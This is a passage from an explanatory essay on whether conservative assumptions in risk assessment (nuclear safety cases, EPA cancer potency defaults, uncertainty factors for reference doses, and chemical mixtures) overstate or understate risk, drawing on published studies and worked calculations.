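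Caution can also enter as a yes-or-no judgement. In one example, specialists were asked whether packages of self-heating waste would release radioactivity if the ventilation failed. They said they could not prove a release was impossible, so the safety assessors assumed one would happen. The plant then seemed to need another fan, a separate electricity supply, a generator and an emergency procedure staff would have to practise yearly. But the specialists had not modelled heat escaping by conduction, and they had assumed nobody would ever restore the cooling. A fuller analysis showed no release could reasonably occur.

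Caution wasted money and effort in these cases, but a value that is cautious for one hazard can also create another. To prevent overheating, the designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid provided four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The real liquid was cooler and the coils overcooled it, so the operators shut two of them down and wrote instructions for restarting them. A disused coil could have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out past the shielding when somebody restarted the coil. Safety reviewers later spotted the danger, before anyone was exposed.

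Caution can harm workers more directly. If an exaggerated estimate of accident risk leads to extra inspections, maintenance staff receive a dose of radiation every year to prevent an accident that may be far less likely or less harmful than estimated. A complicated safety case may also delay the dismantling of an old plant, leaving the original hazard in place for longer.

The Forum chose its examples to teach a lesson, so they do not show how often these problems occur. It reported that excessive caution was the more common fault in British safety cases, but it also gave an example of the opposite. One safety-case author knew that a building had had two fires in ten years, argued that the causes had been dealt with, and put the chance of another at 1 in 10,000 a year. That is 2,000 times lower than the building's past rate, enough to cancel three tenfold exaggerations elsewhere in the same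 calculation.

For calculations that multiply several inputs, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends setting about two of them near the 95th percentile and the rest at their means. It adapted this rule from a US government bulletin that suggested one or two. With independent lognormal inputs spread like those in the five-input example, the rule keeps the result between the 97th and 98th percentiles for three to ten inputs. It would not have helped with the cooling coils, because no single percentile of heat output is conservative for both overheating and overcooling.

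## Whether cancer potency defaults overstate the risk to people

Most of the waste-site comparisons changed the exposure inputs but kept EPA's values for potency, the added cancer risk per unit of daily dose. But the largest exaggeration that critics alleged for a real chemical, the factor of 35,000 for perchloroethylene, came entirely from choices about potency. Potency is also hard to check because researchers cannot give people a suspected carcinogen and count the tumours. They have to rely on studies of animals and of people already exposed through work, medicine or habit.

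### From rodent tumours to a potency figure

Goodman and Wilson (1991), in *Predicting the Carcinogenicity of Chemicals in Humans from Rodent Bioassay Data*, describe the usual cancer test. Researchers divide rats or mice into groups of 50 to 100 and dose them every day for about two years. The top dose is the highest the animals can take without dying, losing a lot of weight or suffering organ damage, and the other doses are rarely less than a tenth of it. With groups this small, researchers may miss an increase in tumours of less than 5 percentage points. A regulator concerned about a risk of 1 in a million therefore has to extrapolate from effects at least 50,000 times larger.

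EPA's older method fitted a curve to the tumour counts and took an upper confidence limit on the curve's linear term. The newer method starts from a benchmark dose, the dose at which the fitted curve predicts a set increase in tumours, usually 5% or 10%. Assessors take the lower confidence limit on that dose, which makes the chemical look more potent, and convert the result to human terms. *Analysis of Cumulative Cancer Risk Associated with Disinfection Byproducts in United States Drinking Water* (2020) applies the newer method to three chemicals that form when waterworks disinfect water.

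Suppose the lower limit on the dose that gives 10% of mice tumours is 5 milligrams per kilogram per day. A straight line from there to zero has a slope of 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02. Scaling by surface area, as EPA did in the 1980s, multiplies this by 13 and gives a human potency of 0.26. EPA has since adopted a milder rule that scales by body weight to the power of 3/4, which according to the National Academies corresponds roughly to metabolic rate. That rule multiplies mouse potency by about 7 and rat potency by about 4, so the human potency in this example would be about 0.14.

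The choice of animal can matter as much as the scaling. Goodman and Wilson report that of 31 chlorinated chemicals that caused liver tumours in mice, only 14 caused tumours anywhere in rats, compared with 60 of 86 other chemicals. For chlorinated chemicals such as perchloroethylene and methylene chloride, an assessor who always uses the most sensitive animal may therefore be relying on mouse liver tumours, which often do not predict tumours even in rats. For butadiene, an industrial gas, potency estimates are much higher when based on mice than on rats. *Use of Biomarker Data and Relative Potencies of Mutagenic Metabolites to Support Derivation of Cancer Unit Risk Values for 1,3-Butadiene from Rodent Tumor Data* (2022) notes that toxicologists generally attribute this to differences in how the two species process the chemical.

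The number of tumours in an animal test has a limited effect on the final figure. If a test finds a significant increase in tumours but some animals get none, the dose that gives half the animals tumours must be fairly close to the top dose. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) puts it within a factor of about 32 of the highest tolerable dose, while the potencies of different carcinogens vary by a factor of nearly 10 million. The review also reports that dividing the highest tolerable dose by 380,000 gives roughly the dose at which EPA's method would predict a risk of 1 in a million. An assessor could therefore use the highest tolerable dose to approximate the result of a two-year cancer test without any tumour data.

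### How rodent potencies compare with human ones

In *Correlation between carcinogenic potency of chemicals in animals and humans* (1988), Allen, Crump and Shipp looked for every substance with reasonably strong evidence of causing cancer in people or animals and usable data on both. They found 23, including aflatoxin, cigarette smoke and saccharin. For each, they estimated the daily dose that would cause cancer in a quarter of those exposed, once from animal tests and once from human studies. They analysed the animal data in many ways, and almost all gave results that correlated strongly with the human estimates, with coefficients as high as 0.9.

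A high correlation means that substances that are potent in animals also tend to be potent in people, but the animal-based estimates could still be too high or too low. If all of them were 100 times too high, the correlation would be the same.

Goodman and Wilson also used Allen's data to compare the size of human and rodent potencies. When they measured dose per kilogram of body weight in both species, the ratio of human to rodent potency centred on about 1. The ratios were roughly lognormally distributed, with about two-thirds within a factor of five of the centre. Surface-area scaling assumes a ratio of 5.9 for rats and 13 for mice, and Goodman and Wilson judged both figures more likely to overstate human risk than to understate it. They could not check how Allen's group had estimated people's exposure, because the detailed calculations were unpublished.

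Nichols and Zeckhauser found little evidence to favour either scaling rule, and these data favour body weight for a typical substance. But an assessor does not know where in the scatter a new chemical lies. A lognormal distribution with that much scatter has a mean about 3.7 times its median, so the factors of 5.9 and 13 are only about 1.6 and 3.6 times the mean ratio. The same two factors lie at about the 86th and 94th percentiles, which makes surface-area scaling by itself a fairly ordinary upper bound. Some of the scatter must come from poor records of human exposure, though, and better records would reduce it and make the same factors look more cautious.

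The upper confidence limit usually added another factor of two or three, which multiplies the effect of the scaling. Together, the two steps would make the older potency figures about 12 to 39 times too high for a typical substance, or 3 to 11 times the mean. The 3/4-power rule cuts these factors by a third to a half. The steps do compound, but the result is far smaller than 35,000. Most of that larger number probably came from the shape of the curve at low doses. These comparisons do not test that shape, because they concern doses high enough to cause many cancers.

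For a single chemical, the error in either direction can be much larger. The National Research Council warned that converting potency from one species to another can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

Some of the agreement between species may also come from the design of the tests. Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993) discuss this problem for rats and mice in *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?* Each species' potency must be close to the inverse of its highest tolerable dose, and those doses are similar in the two species, so the potencies will correlate even if the tumours have little in common. The problem is less serious for Allen's comparison because human potencies come from a different kind of study. Some of it may remain, since toxicity also limits how much of a cancer drug doctors can give a patient.

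Toxicologists still disagree about how far to trust the rodent tests. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* (2022) quotes a National Academies committee that found estimates from animals generally in line with those from people. *Cell proliferation and carcinogenesis* (2024) argues that the long-term tests often fail to predict what happens in people. Both could be right if rodents predict potency fairly well for substances that cause cancer in people, and if many other substances cause cancer only in rodents.

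### Substances with no clear effect in people

Comparisons like Allen's have a selection problem. Suppose two chemicals are equally potent in rats, but in people one is ten times more potent than predicted from the rat data and the other ten times less. Epidemiologists are much more likely to detect the effects of the more potent one, so it is more likely to be included in the comparison. The sample therefore overstates how sensitive people are, relative to rodents, to carcinogens in general. Allen's group reduced the problem by accepting substances whose only strong evidence of carcinogenicity came from animals, but they still needed human data good enough to estimate potency.

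The sample leaves out far more substances than it includes. Of 266 chemicals that US government programmes had tested adequately in rats and mice, 51% caused tumours in at least one sex of one species. In 1987 the International Agency for Research on Cancer listed only about 30 substances, mixtures and treatments as proven causes of human cancer.

Goodman and Wilson got around this by using human studies that had found no clear effect, which can still set an upper limit on a chemical's potency. For 22 chemicals, they used the most sensitive result in rodents to predict how many cancers the exposed people should have had, then compared the prediction with the best human study. The prediction was consistent with the human data for 18 chemicals. Two had too little human data, and the other two, the cancer drug actinomycin D and the industrial chemical vinylidene chloride, were inconsistent.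 They thought better data might resolve the two inconsistencies, because the rodent test of actinomycin D was unsuitable for the comparison and nobody knew the workers' dose of vinylidene chloride.

Agreement for 18 of 22 chemicals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Goodman and Wilson counted a chemical as consistent if the rodent data predicted too few cancers for the human study to detect. If the rodent data predict 2 extra cancers among workers who would have had 20 anyway, a count of 20 fits that prediction, but it fits a potency of zero equally well. The comparison can identify a rodent estimate that is far too high, but it cannot show that the other estimates are accurate, or even that the chemicals cause cancer in people.

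Their worked example, petrol vapour, shows how easily human and rat potency estimates can agree by accident. The highest death rate from kidney cancer reported among petroleum workers with at least 20 years' exposure was 0.15%, against 0.071% in the general population. Dividing the difference by an estimated dose of 2.8 milligrams per kilogram per day gave a human potency of 0.00028. The kidney cancer rate in male rats that breathed the vapour implied a potency of 0.00042. But the human calculation treated a workplace dose as a lifelong one, and averaging 20 years of exposure over 70 would make the human figure 3.5 times higher. More seriously, EPA later attributed this type of rat kidney tumour to a protein that people seem to lack, so the rat figure may have little bearing on human risk.

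Weak negative results can also make a chemical look safer than it is. In the late 1970s, benzene was known to cause leukaemia in people, but tests had not clearly shown that it causes cancer in rodents. Nobody had yet run a test with enough animals, high enough doses and a long enough exposure. When researchers did, they found cancer at about the rate they had expected from the human data.

### Whether a straight line is cautious at low doses

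Critics directed their strongest complaint at the straight line that EPA draws from high doses down to zero. Bailar, Crouch and colleagues (1988), in *One‐Hit Models of Carcinogenesis*, tested the common belief that this kind of extrapolation rarely understates risk. They used the one-hit model, which gets its name from the idea that a single event in a cell can start a cancer:

share with tumours = 1 − (1 − background share) × exp(−potency × dose)

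The curve is almost straight at low doses and flattens as the share of animals with tumours approaches 100%. Bailar and colleagues used 1,212 tests of 308 substances, each test with an undosed group and two dosed groups. They separated the results by tumour site, sex, species and chemical, which gave 8,432 data sets. For each one, they fitted the curve to the undosed and top-dose groups, then checked whether it predicted the tumours in the middle group.

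The curve was too low in some data sets and too high in others, each substantially more often than chance would produce. Where it was too low, tumours had risen faster between zero and the middle dose than the model allows. This may be because some chemicals cause cancer only after enzymes in the body convert them into something else. Once those enzymes are working at full capacity, a higher dose adds little risk, so a line drawn from the top dose will understate the risk at lower doses.

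Finkel cited work of this kind in 1989 as evidence that the straight-line model is not unduly cautious on average, but the published result is narrower. Bailar's group tested doses that were large fractions of the maximum, and they said they could not tell whether the model would also underestimate risk at smaller doses. A chemical might be more potent than the model predicts at half the maximum dose and harmless at a thousandth of it. Their data show that the model is not always cautious, but they don't show whether it is usually cautious at the doses that concern regulators.

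Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice a single dose of a carcinogen that starts skin tumours, then treated some of them with a promoter, a substance that makes such tumours grow. Among the promoted mice, cutting the carcinogen dose 30-fold reduced the effect only threefold, so extrapolating in a straight line from high doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more. Among the mice given no promoter, only doses high enough to cause ulcers produced tumours quickly, and a straight line would have overstated the risk. The researchers warned that single large doses may be a poor guide to continuous small ones. If people already have plenty of exposure to promoters, the promoted mice may be the more relevant group.

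EPA can also lower a potency estimate by modelling how the body handles the chemical, as it did with methylene chloride, where it cut the estimate ninefold. Portier and Kaplan's analysis implied a 1.5-fold rise from the original estimate at the 95th percentile. Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of the mean, which critics of upper bounds would normally want regulators to use. If EPA's new figure was the median of a lognormal distribution and Portier and Kaplan's was its 95th percentile, the mean was about 3.5 times EPA's figure. A regulator aiming for the mean would then have cut the original estimate by a factor of about 2.6. On those assumptions, the old default was too high, as the critics said, but most of the ninefold cut came from using the median instead of the mean.

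### The typical person and the average person

All these comparisons assume that people are equally sensitive to carcinogens. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that EPA stop assuming this. The committee, which included Finkel, suggested that until better data arrived, EPA use a lognormal distribution in which a person at the 95th percentile is 10 to 50 times as sensitive as the median person. The mean of a lognormal distribution is above its median, so if EPA's estimates describe the median person, they understate the average risk and therefore the total number of cancers.

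The size of the correction depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Sensitivity at the 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Share of cancers among the most sensitive 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 25 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 50 | 17 | 77% |

The committee's best-known figure, a sevenfold increase in estimates of population risk, comes from the middle row. That row also implies a strong claim about human biology, that 5% of people suffer more than three-fifths of the cancers a chemical causes. In 1994 the National Research Council reported Finkel's earlier finding that most common risk factors less than double a person's susceptibility and many of the powerful ones are rare, although several important factors may be both common and powerful. Common, weak factors alone could produce the 25-fold spread only if there were about 32 of them, all independent and each doubling the susceptibility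 of half the population.

Bogen, who had calculated the effect of stacked upper bounds 20 years earlier, rejected the sevenfold correction in *Does EPA Underestimate Cancer Risks by Ignoring Susceptibility Differences?* (2014). Bogen argued that EPA's estimates have always described the average risk in each group, not the median risk. Suppose that in a study of people, nine in ten have a 0.1% risk of cancer and the tenth has a 9.1% risk. The median risk is 0.1%, but the average is 1%, and about 1% of a large group will get cancer. Dividing the number of cancers by the number of people therefore gives the average risk, whether or not the researchers know that sensitivity varies.

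In *EPA Underestimates, Oversimplifies, Miscommunicates, and Mismanages Cancer Risks by Ignoring Human Susceptibility*, Finkel (2014) answered that both animal tests and human studies probably estimate the median. In a rejoinder, *Unveiling Variability and Uncertainty for Better Science and Decisions on Cancer Risks*, Bogen (2014) denied that large human studies underestimate risk by sampling too few very sensitive people. The arithmetic supports him, because with the 25-fold spread, the average sensitivity of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 21%, far less than a factor of seven.

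Human studies can understate the average for other reasons, though. Finkel pointed out in 1989 that they mostly follow small groups of relatively healthy workers. High exposures also hide some of the variation, since nobody's risk can exceed 100%. With the 25-fold spread, a dose that gives the median person a 10% risk would give the group an average risk of about 22%, while a straight line implies 68%. Extrapolating down from that group would therefore understate the average risk at low doses about threefold.

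For potencies based on rodents, the dispute depends on which human the animals resemble, and no rodent test can check this. Laboratory strains are so uniform that their median and average are nearly the same. Finkel has to assume that the animals represent the median person and that people vary about as widely as the committee supposed. Bogen has to assume that EPA's scaled figure is high enough to cover the average person.

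The comparisons with human data support Bogen, though not decisively. If human studies measure something close to the population average, and rodent potencies per kilogram match them, then the rodent figure predicts that average without a sevenfold correction, and EPA's scaling adds caution. Even if Finkel is right, the correction is about as large as the surface-area factors of 5.9 and 13, so the errors from omitting it and from scaling by surface area would roughly cancel. The older defaults would then be far too high for a typical person but close to right for the population average.

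Bogen also reported a correlation of 0.88 between upper bounds on potency from human and animal studies of 24 substances. Like Allen's correlation, it measures agreement on the order of the substances, not on the size of the estimates. Allen's group had already found 23 substances in 1988, which suggests that the evidence grows slowly.

Finkel and Bogen disagreed less about sensitive individuals. By Finkel's account, Bogen endorsed the committee's other adjustment, which raises estimates of *individual* risk to reflect the upper tail, but thought it should have little influence on policy. Bogen himself concluded that EPA should use both an upper bound that allows for differences in sensitivity and a best prediction for the average person. A single potency figure combines the questions of whom to protect and how many cancers to expect, and using both estimates would separate them.

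In *Talking Points for EPA IRIS Workshop*, a talk to EPA the same year, Finkel (2014) granted that the agency's cancer potencies may be conservative for the typical person, but said they could be conservative for the millions of more sensitive people only by accident. But an estimate that is 12 to 39 times too high for a typical person also covers anyone up to 12 to 39 times as sensitive, which is between 90% and 97% of the population given the 25-fold spread. This protection is accidental, as Finkel said, and it shrinks whenever EPA replaces a cautious default with a more accurate value. That gives EPA a reason to add an explicit allowance for susceptibility at the same time. In its recommendations, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) complained that EPA still typically did not quantify how differences in susceptibility affect the people at greatest risk.

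Standard rodent studies leave out the very young, a sensitive group, almost entirely. Dosing begins at about eight weeks, when the animals are young adults, so the studies can miss harm that starts in the womb or in infancy. Assessors can multiply potency by an additional default factor to account for early exposure.

Finkel also told EPA about 1-bromopropane, a solvent with no official potency estimate. A test completed around 2009 had found an eightfold excess of tumours in animals that breathed it at 62 parts per million. Five years later, some workers were still breathing 50 to 100 parts per million or more, and EPA's database had no entry for it. An assessor who adds up only the official figures is using the least cautious default possible for such a chemical, a potency of zero.

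## Whether multiplied safety factors give too much protection

For harms other than cancer, such as liver or nerve damage, toxicologists usually assume that a small enough dose does nothing. Regulators therefore set a daily dose they consider safe instead of calculating a risk. They take a dose that test animals tolerated and divide it by several uncertainty factors. Each factor is usually 10 or 3 and is meant to cover one gap in knowledge. If every factor is an upper bound, multiplying them gives a stricter limit than regulators intended.

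### How assessors derive a reference dose

EPA calls the safe daily dose a reference dose. It is an estimate, uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, of how much people can take in every day for life without appreciable risk, and it is meant to cover sensitive groups. The calculation usually starts from the highest dose in a study that caused no harm the researchers could detect. Swartout, Price and colleagues (1998), in *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose*, examined the factors EPA uses, which cover five gaps:

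| Gap | Why the safe dose may be lower |
|---|---|
| Animal to human | People may be more sensitive than the test species |
| Differences between people | Infants, old people or the sick may react to doses that healthy adults tolerate |
| Short to long studies | A dose that is harmless for a few months may do damage over a lifetime |
| Harmful to harmless dose | Even the lowest dose tested did some harm |
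| Missing studies | An effect nobody tested for, such as on reproduction, may appear at a lower dose |

Assessors use a safety factor of 3 instead of 10 when the data reduce an uncertainty but don't eliminate it. The 3 is the square root of 10, rounded, so assessors treat two factors of 3 multiplied together as 10.

Suppose rats tolerate 60 milligrams of a hypothetical solvent per kilogram of body weight a day in a 90-day study, and nobody has tested its effect on reproduction. The assessor divides this dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by 10 because some people may be more sensitive than others, by 10 because the study was short, and by 3 because there is no reproductive study. The combined factor is 3,000, so the reference dose is 0.02 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 1.4 milligrams a day for a 70 kg adult.

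### Ten to the power root n

The compounding argument is at its purest if each 10 is the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. People would then be as likely to be less sensitive than rats as more sensitive, and the 10 would be there only in case they are much more sensitive. If the factors are independent, the general formula for compounding reduces to a short one:

95th percentile of the product of n factors = 10^√n

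For 95% confidence, the combined factor is 26 for two factors of ten, 54 for three and 100 for four, whereas multiplying them gives 100, 1,000 and 10,000. These are original calculations, not published results. An assessor who wanted 95% confidence and multiplied four tens would set the limit 100 times too low. For the solvent, the divisor would fall from 3,000 to about 64, and the reference dose would rise to almost 1 milligram per kilogram.

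The assumption that the factors have a median of 1 is weak. A sensitive person is by definition at least as sensitive as a typical one, so the factor for differences between people cannot be below 1. The factor for going from a harmful dose to a harmless one cannot be below 1 either, and the factor for longer exposure rarely is. If a factor's typical value is above 1, part of the 10 used for it corrects a real bias, and only the rest is a safety margin that compounds.

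In a 1997 manuscript, Swartout and colleagues assumed that every factor had a median of 3.16, a 95th percentile of 10 and a minimum of 1. In their simulations, the 95th percentile of the product was 51 for two factors, 234 for three and 1,040 for four. Under these assumptions, the solvent's divisor would be about 450, seven times the figure based on a median of 1.

The median of 3.16 came mainly from EPA's practice of using 3 as its reduced factor, and Swartout and colleagues called it their least supported choice. With four factors, the root-n method gives a combined factor of about 400 if the median is 2 and about 1,600 if it is 4. Estimating how much the factors overprotect therefore requires knowing their typical values as well as their upper limits.

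*Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses* (Gaylor and Kodell, 2000) used databases of measured ratios instead. It proposed a "Rule of 3s", with divisors of 33 for one gap, 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four. These divisors exceed the estimated 95th percentile, and multiplying them by another 3 gets near the 99th.

| Number of factors | Tens multiplied | EPA's usual total | 95th percentile, median of 1 | 95th percentile, Swartout and colleagues | Rule of 3s, Gaylor and Kodell |
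|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 51 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 54 | 234 | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 1,040 | 900 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 172 | 4,440 | – |

EPA already reduces the product when four or five factors apply, which removes much of the compounding. The excess is largest with three factors, where EPA's value of 1,000 is three to four times the estimates in the last two columns. With only one factor, Gaylor and Kodell's rule is stricter than EPA's.

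Whether the table shows overprotection also depends on which factor is used as the benchmark. If a single 10 gives the right level of caution, the combined factors are two to four times too large. The benchmark could instead be the traditional 100 for animal studies, which is at about the 99th percentile of Swartout's distribution for two factors. To match that level elsewhere, EPA would need to change only the total for three factors, from 1,000 to about 500.

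The history of the 100-fold safety factor gives some support for trusting it. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace it to a 1954 proposal by two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who chose it arbitrarily. Experts split it into two factors of 10 only in the 1970s and early 1980s. When the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each 10 again in 1993, he chose values that still multiplied to 100, so that the change "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". Because nobody arrived at the 100 by multiplying two upper bounds, the criticism about compounding applies better to later factors, such as those for short or missing studies.

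### Whether ten is an upper bound

The best direct test of the animal-to-human factor uses cancer drugs, because doctors give them to people at doses that cause side effects. Martin and colleagues report a comparison of 61 drugs in which researchers divided the dose that killed a tenth of the animals by the highest dose patients could tolerate. The ratio exceeded 10 for 37% of the drugs in mice, 19% in rats, 5% in monkeys and 3% in dogs. A factor of 10 is therefore about the 95th percentile for monkeys and dogs, but only the 81st for rats and the 63rd for mice, the two species toxicologists use most.

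Much of this pattern comes from body size. The scaling rule that EPA now uses for cancer potency predicts a typical ratio of about 7 for mice and 4 for rats, but only 1.4 for dogs. A factor of 10 therefore leaves little margin when the study used mice and a wide margin when it used dogs. The drug data have faults, since the patients had advanced cancer and were probably more sensitive than healthy adults, and most of the drugs went straight into the blood.

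One analysis used 490 lethal-dose tests on rats as a stand-in for differences between people. It found that 8% of the chemicals needed a safety factor above 10, which would put 10 at the 92nd percentile. Human data suggest that a factor of 10 protects less than this. Martin and colleagues cite a distribution, based mainly on healthy adults, with a median of 3.8 and a 95th percentile of 44, which puts 10 at only about the 75th percentile.

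Newborns are a particular concern because their bodies clear many chemicals slowly. The usual factor of 10 includes a factor of about 3.2 for differences in how people absorb, break down and excrete a chemical. A study of 44 drugs compared how long they stayed in children's bodies with the average for adults. They stayed more than 3.2 times as long in 70% of premature babies in their first week and in about a quarter of other babies up to two months old, but not in any older children.

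If two safety factors are independent and equally spread, each needs to be at only the 88th percentile for their product to reach the 95th. Compounding can therefore make up for factors that are too small individually. In that case, an assessor who corrected for compounding without first checking the size of each factor would remove protection that people need.

Martin and colleagues compared several estimates of how often a factor of 100 is too small for both steps together, which ranged from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%. They preferred an estimate of 15 to 20% for chemicals tested in rats, which was based on human data and adjusted for body size. In a Dutch analysis, 100 was large enough for an estimated 88% of chemicals tested in rats and 79% of those tested in mice. Covering 95% of chemicals would take a factor of about 210 for rats and 370 for mice, by the same analysis.

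These results contradict the claim that the traditional factor of 100 is a worst case. They are weaker evidence about divisors of 1,000 or 3,000, where the extra factors may be too large. They also come from small or unusual sets of chemicals, and Martin and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows in which direction this biases the results.

The protection is also uneven. Another study in their review examined reference doses for 126 chemicals. Of those based on dogs, 98% fell within the most cautious 5% of the plausible range, compared with 39% for rats and 23% for mice. Two chemicals with the same total factor can therefore have very different margins only because one was tested in dogs. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance reduces this problem by scaling for body size and multiplying by 2.5, which gives a factor of 10 for rats, 17.5 for mice and 3.5 for dogs.

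The starting dose can also be too high. A study with few animals often misses an effect, so the highest dose at which it observed no harm can still harm some animals, in some cases as many as a quarter of them. A weaker study then produces a looser exposure limit. Assessors can avoid this by starting from the lower confidence limit on a benchmark dose, as they do for carcinogens, because it falls when the data are poor.

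### Stating how many people a dose should protect

These percentiles don't measure how many people remain at risk. A factor that is large enough for 95% of chemicals may still leave some sensitive people unprotected, depending on how the assessor defined "sensitive". Hattis, Baird and Goble (2002), in *A Straw Man Proposal for a Quantitative Definition of the RfD*, suggested making the goal explicit. A reference dose would have to keep the added incidence of a minimally adverse effect below 1 in 100,000 in the general population, with 95% confidence. The limit for an identifiable sensitive group would be 1 in 1,000.

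They then analysed 18 existing reference doses, which met the 1-in-100,000 target with slightly better than 50% confidence, but generally not with 95%. By that standard, the existing limits were closer to mid-range estimates than to stacked upper bounds. The target is demanding, though, because it allows hardly anyone to suffer even a minor effect. A figure of 1 in 100,000 is also too small to check in animal studies, so the result depends on how sensitivity is assumed to vary among the most sensitive people. A regulator who would accept 1 in 1,000 for a mild, reversible effect might find the same limits cautious enough.

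In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, Chiu and Slob (2015) turned the idea into a general method, developed alongside a World Health Organization project. The regulator chooses how large an effect to prevent, what share of people may still suffer it, and how confident to be. For example, the regulator might seek the dose at which only 1% of people lose more than 10% of their body weight. The assessor then combines distributions for the starting dose, the step from animals to people and the differences between people, and takes the lower confidence limit on the final dose. In their examples, the 90% confidence interval for that dose spanned a factor of 40 to 60.

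The conventional method does not show this uncertainty. Chiu (2020) wrote in slides for the Society for Risk Analysis that assessors assume a reference dose is conservative, "but unclear by how much", and that it becomes more conservative as more factors are applied. For *Beyond the RfD* (2018), Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues automated the new method and assembled 1,464 reference doses for 608 chemicals to test whether it could replace the conventional one.

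A recent application shows how safety factors compound and why the result may not be overprotective. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) concerns HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical often called GenX. The conventional factors gave a reference dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day. The World Health Organization method, with a target of 1% of people affected, gave a stricter dose of 0.0005.

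This result follows from the input ranges, which were 8 to 15 for body size, 0.33 to 3 for other differences between species, and 2.2 to 42 for differences between people. If those limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles of lognormal distributions, the median for differences between people is 9.7, so the usual factor of 10 is almost exactly in the middle of that distribution.

Multiplying the three upper limits would have given a divisor of about 1,900. Dividing the study's starting dose of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram by that number would have produced a reference dose of about 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram, nearly five times stricter than the result of the full calculation. Multiplying true upper bounds would therefore have given more protection than the target level, but the conventional method doesn't multiply true upper bounds.

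The dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene is a similar case. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen et al., 2023) used the method to estimate the risk of nerve damage from breathing air at the concentration EPA treats as safe for effects other than cancer. The upper confidence limit was 0.3 to 1.5 cases per 1,000 people. The cancer risk at the same concentration was 1 in 100,000, so the risk of nerve damage at this supposedly safe level may be 30 to 150 times the cancer risk. This ratio is rough because both estimates are cautious and come from different methods.

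Some scientists conclude that regulators should stop treating the reference dose as a line between safe and unsafe. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (2023), a consensus statement, argues that people's thresholds differ so much that some are likely to react below the reference dose. It recommends the probabilistic methods instead. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* (2025) applies them to preliminary hazard assessment, using data for 10,145 substances. EPA had still not formally adopted a probabilistic approach when the HFPO-DA assessment came out in 2026.

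Cooke (2010), in *Conundrums with Uncertainty Factors*, raised a more basic objection to reading the factors as probabilities. Assessors use the same animal-to-human factor for short and long studies. Taken literally, this means that if people are four times as sensitive as rats to a chemical over three months, they are exactly four times as sensitive over a lifetime. Measurements in rats over both periods and in people over three months would then determine the human lifetime value exactly, which would not hold for real chemicals. If the factors are also assumed to be independent, as is usual, the calculation depends on a condition with zero probability. Cooke was criticizing authors who call the factors overprotective, but his objection also weakens calculations that multiply the same kinds of ratios to show that the factors protect too little. He suggested replacing the factors with statistical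 models of how the responses vary together.

### Whether the factors leave room for mixtures

People take in many chemicals at once, but each reference dose covers only one. European scientific committees have argued that substances that act in different ways should have a negligible combined effect if each stays at its safe level. Some regulators and scientists also suppose that the safety factors are large enough to cover any combined effect that remains.

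Martin and colleagues rejected both ideas. The original safety factor of 100 was partly meant to cover chemicals that reinforce each other's effects, but experts dropped that purpose when they divided it into a factor of 10 for differences between species and another 10 for differences among people. An international panel on pesticides explained in 1981 that the possible combinations were unlimited and the data scarce. It did not claim that the factor was large enough to cover them.

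Even when chemicals act independently, their risks can add up. If each of 100 chemicals harms 1 person in 10,000, together they harm about 1 in 100. If their doses add, the effect can be larger, because amounts that are harmless separately may together exceed a threshold. Ten chemicals that act alike, each at its own reference dose, are equivalent to one chemical at ten times its reference dose. Martin and colleagues found no case in mammals where assuming independent action correctly predicted a shared effect of chemicals with different mechanisms. That assumption consistently predicted too little harm, while adding the doses usually predicted the effect correctly.

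*Chemical Mixtures in the EU Population* (2022) suggests how much of the margin mixtures might use up. It divided the level of each chemical in people's bodies by the level considered safe, then added the results to get a hazard index. An index above 1 means the combined exposure exceeds what is considered safe. The index was 2.8 for a child with median levels of every chemical and 9.2 for an adult at the 95th percentile for every chemical.

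If every safe level included a factor of 100, the child with an index of 2.8 would still have a combined margin of about 36, so the index doesn't mean that the child will be harmed. The index tends to overstate the danger because it adds chemicals that damage different organs, but it also tends to understate it because it covers only 17 substances for children and 20 for adults. The published ratios imply that the highly exposed adult's exposure to at least one chemical was at least 1.7 times the limit for that chemical, so mixtures are not the only problem for that adult.

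Martin and colleagues suggested that regulators consider building extra safety into every single-chemical assessment, possibly as another uncertainty factor, until they know more about combined exposures. Another factor would add to the compounding, but unlike a factor with a median of 1, it would correct for combined exposures that nearly everyone has, so much of it would not be surplus caution.

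## Whether caution belongs in the assumptions or in the decision

A regulator who wants a margin for mixtures, or for anything else nobody has measured, can take a realistic estimate of the risk and set a stricter limit instead of adding another uncertainty factor. This might give people the same protection, and everyone could see the margin because it would be in the decision rather than the estimate. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a National Academies report known as the Red Book, set out the division between assessing a risk and managing it, and noted that managing it "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about acceptable risk and reasonable cost. People who accept this division still disagree about which stage should include the caution. Better data can reduce the uncertainty but cannot show who should decide how to respond to it.

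### Deciding on the expected risk

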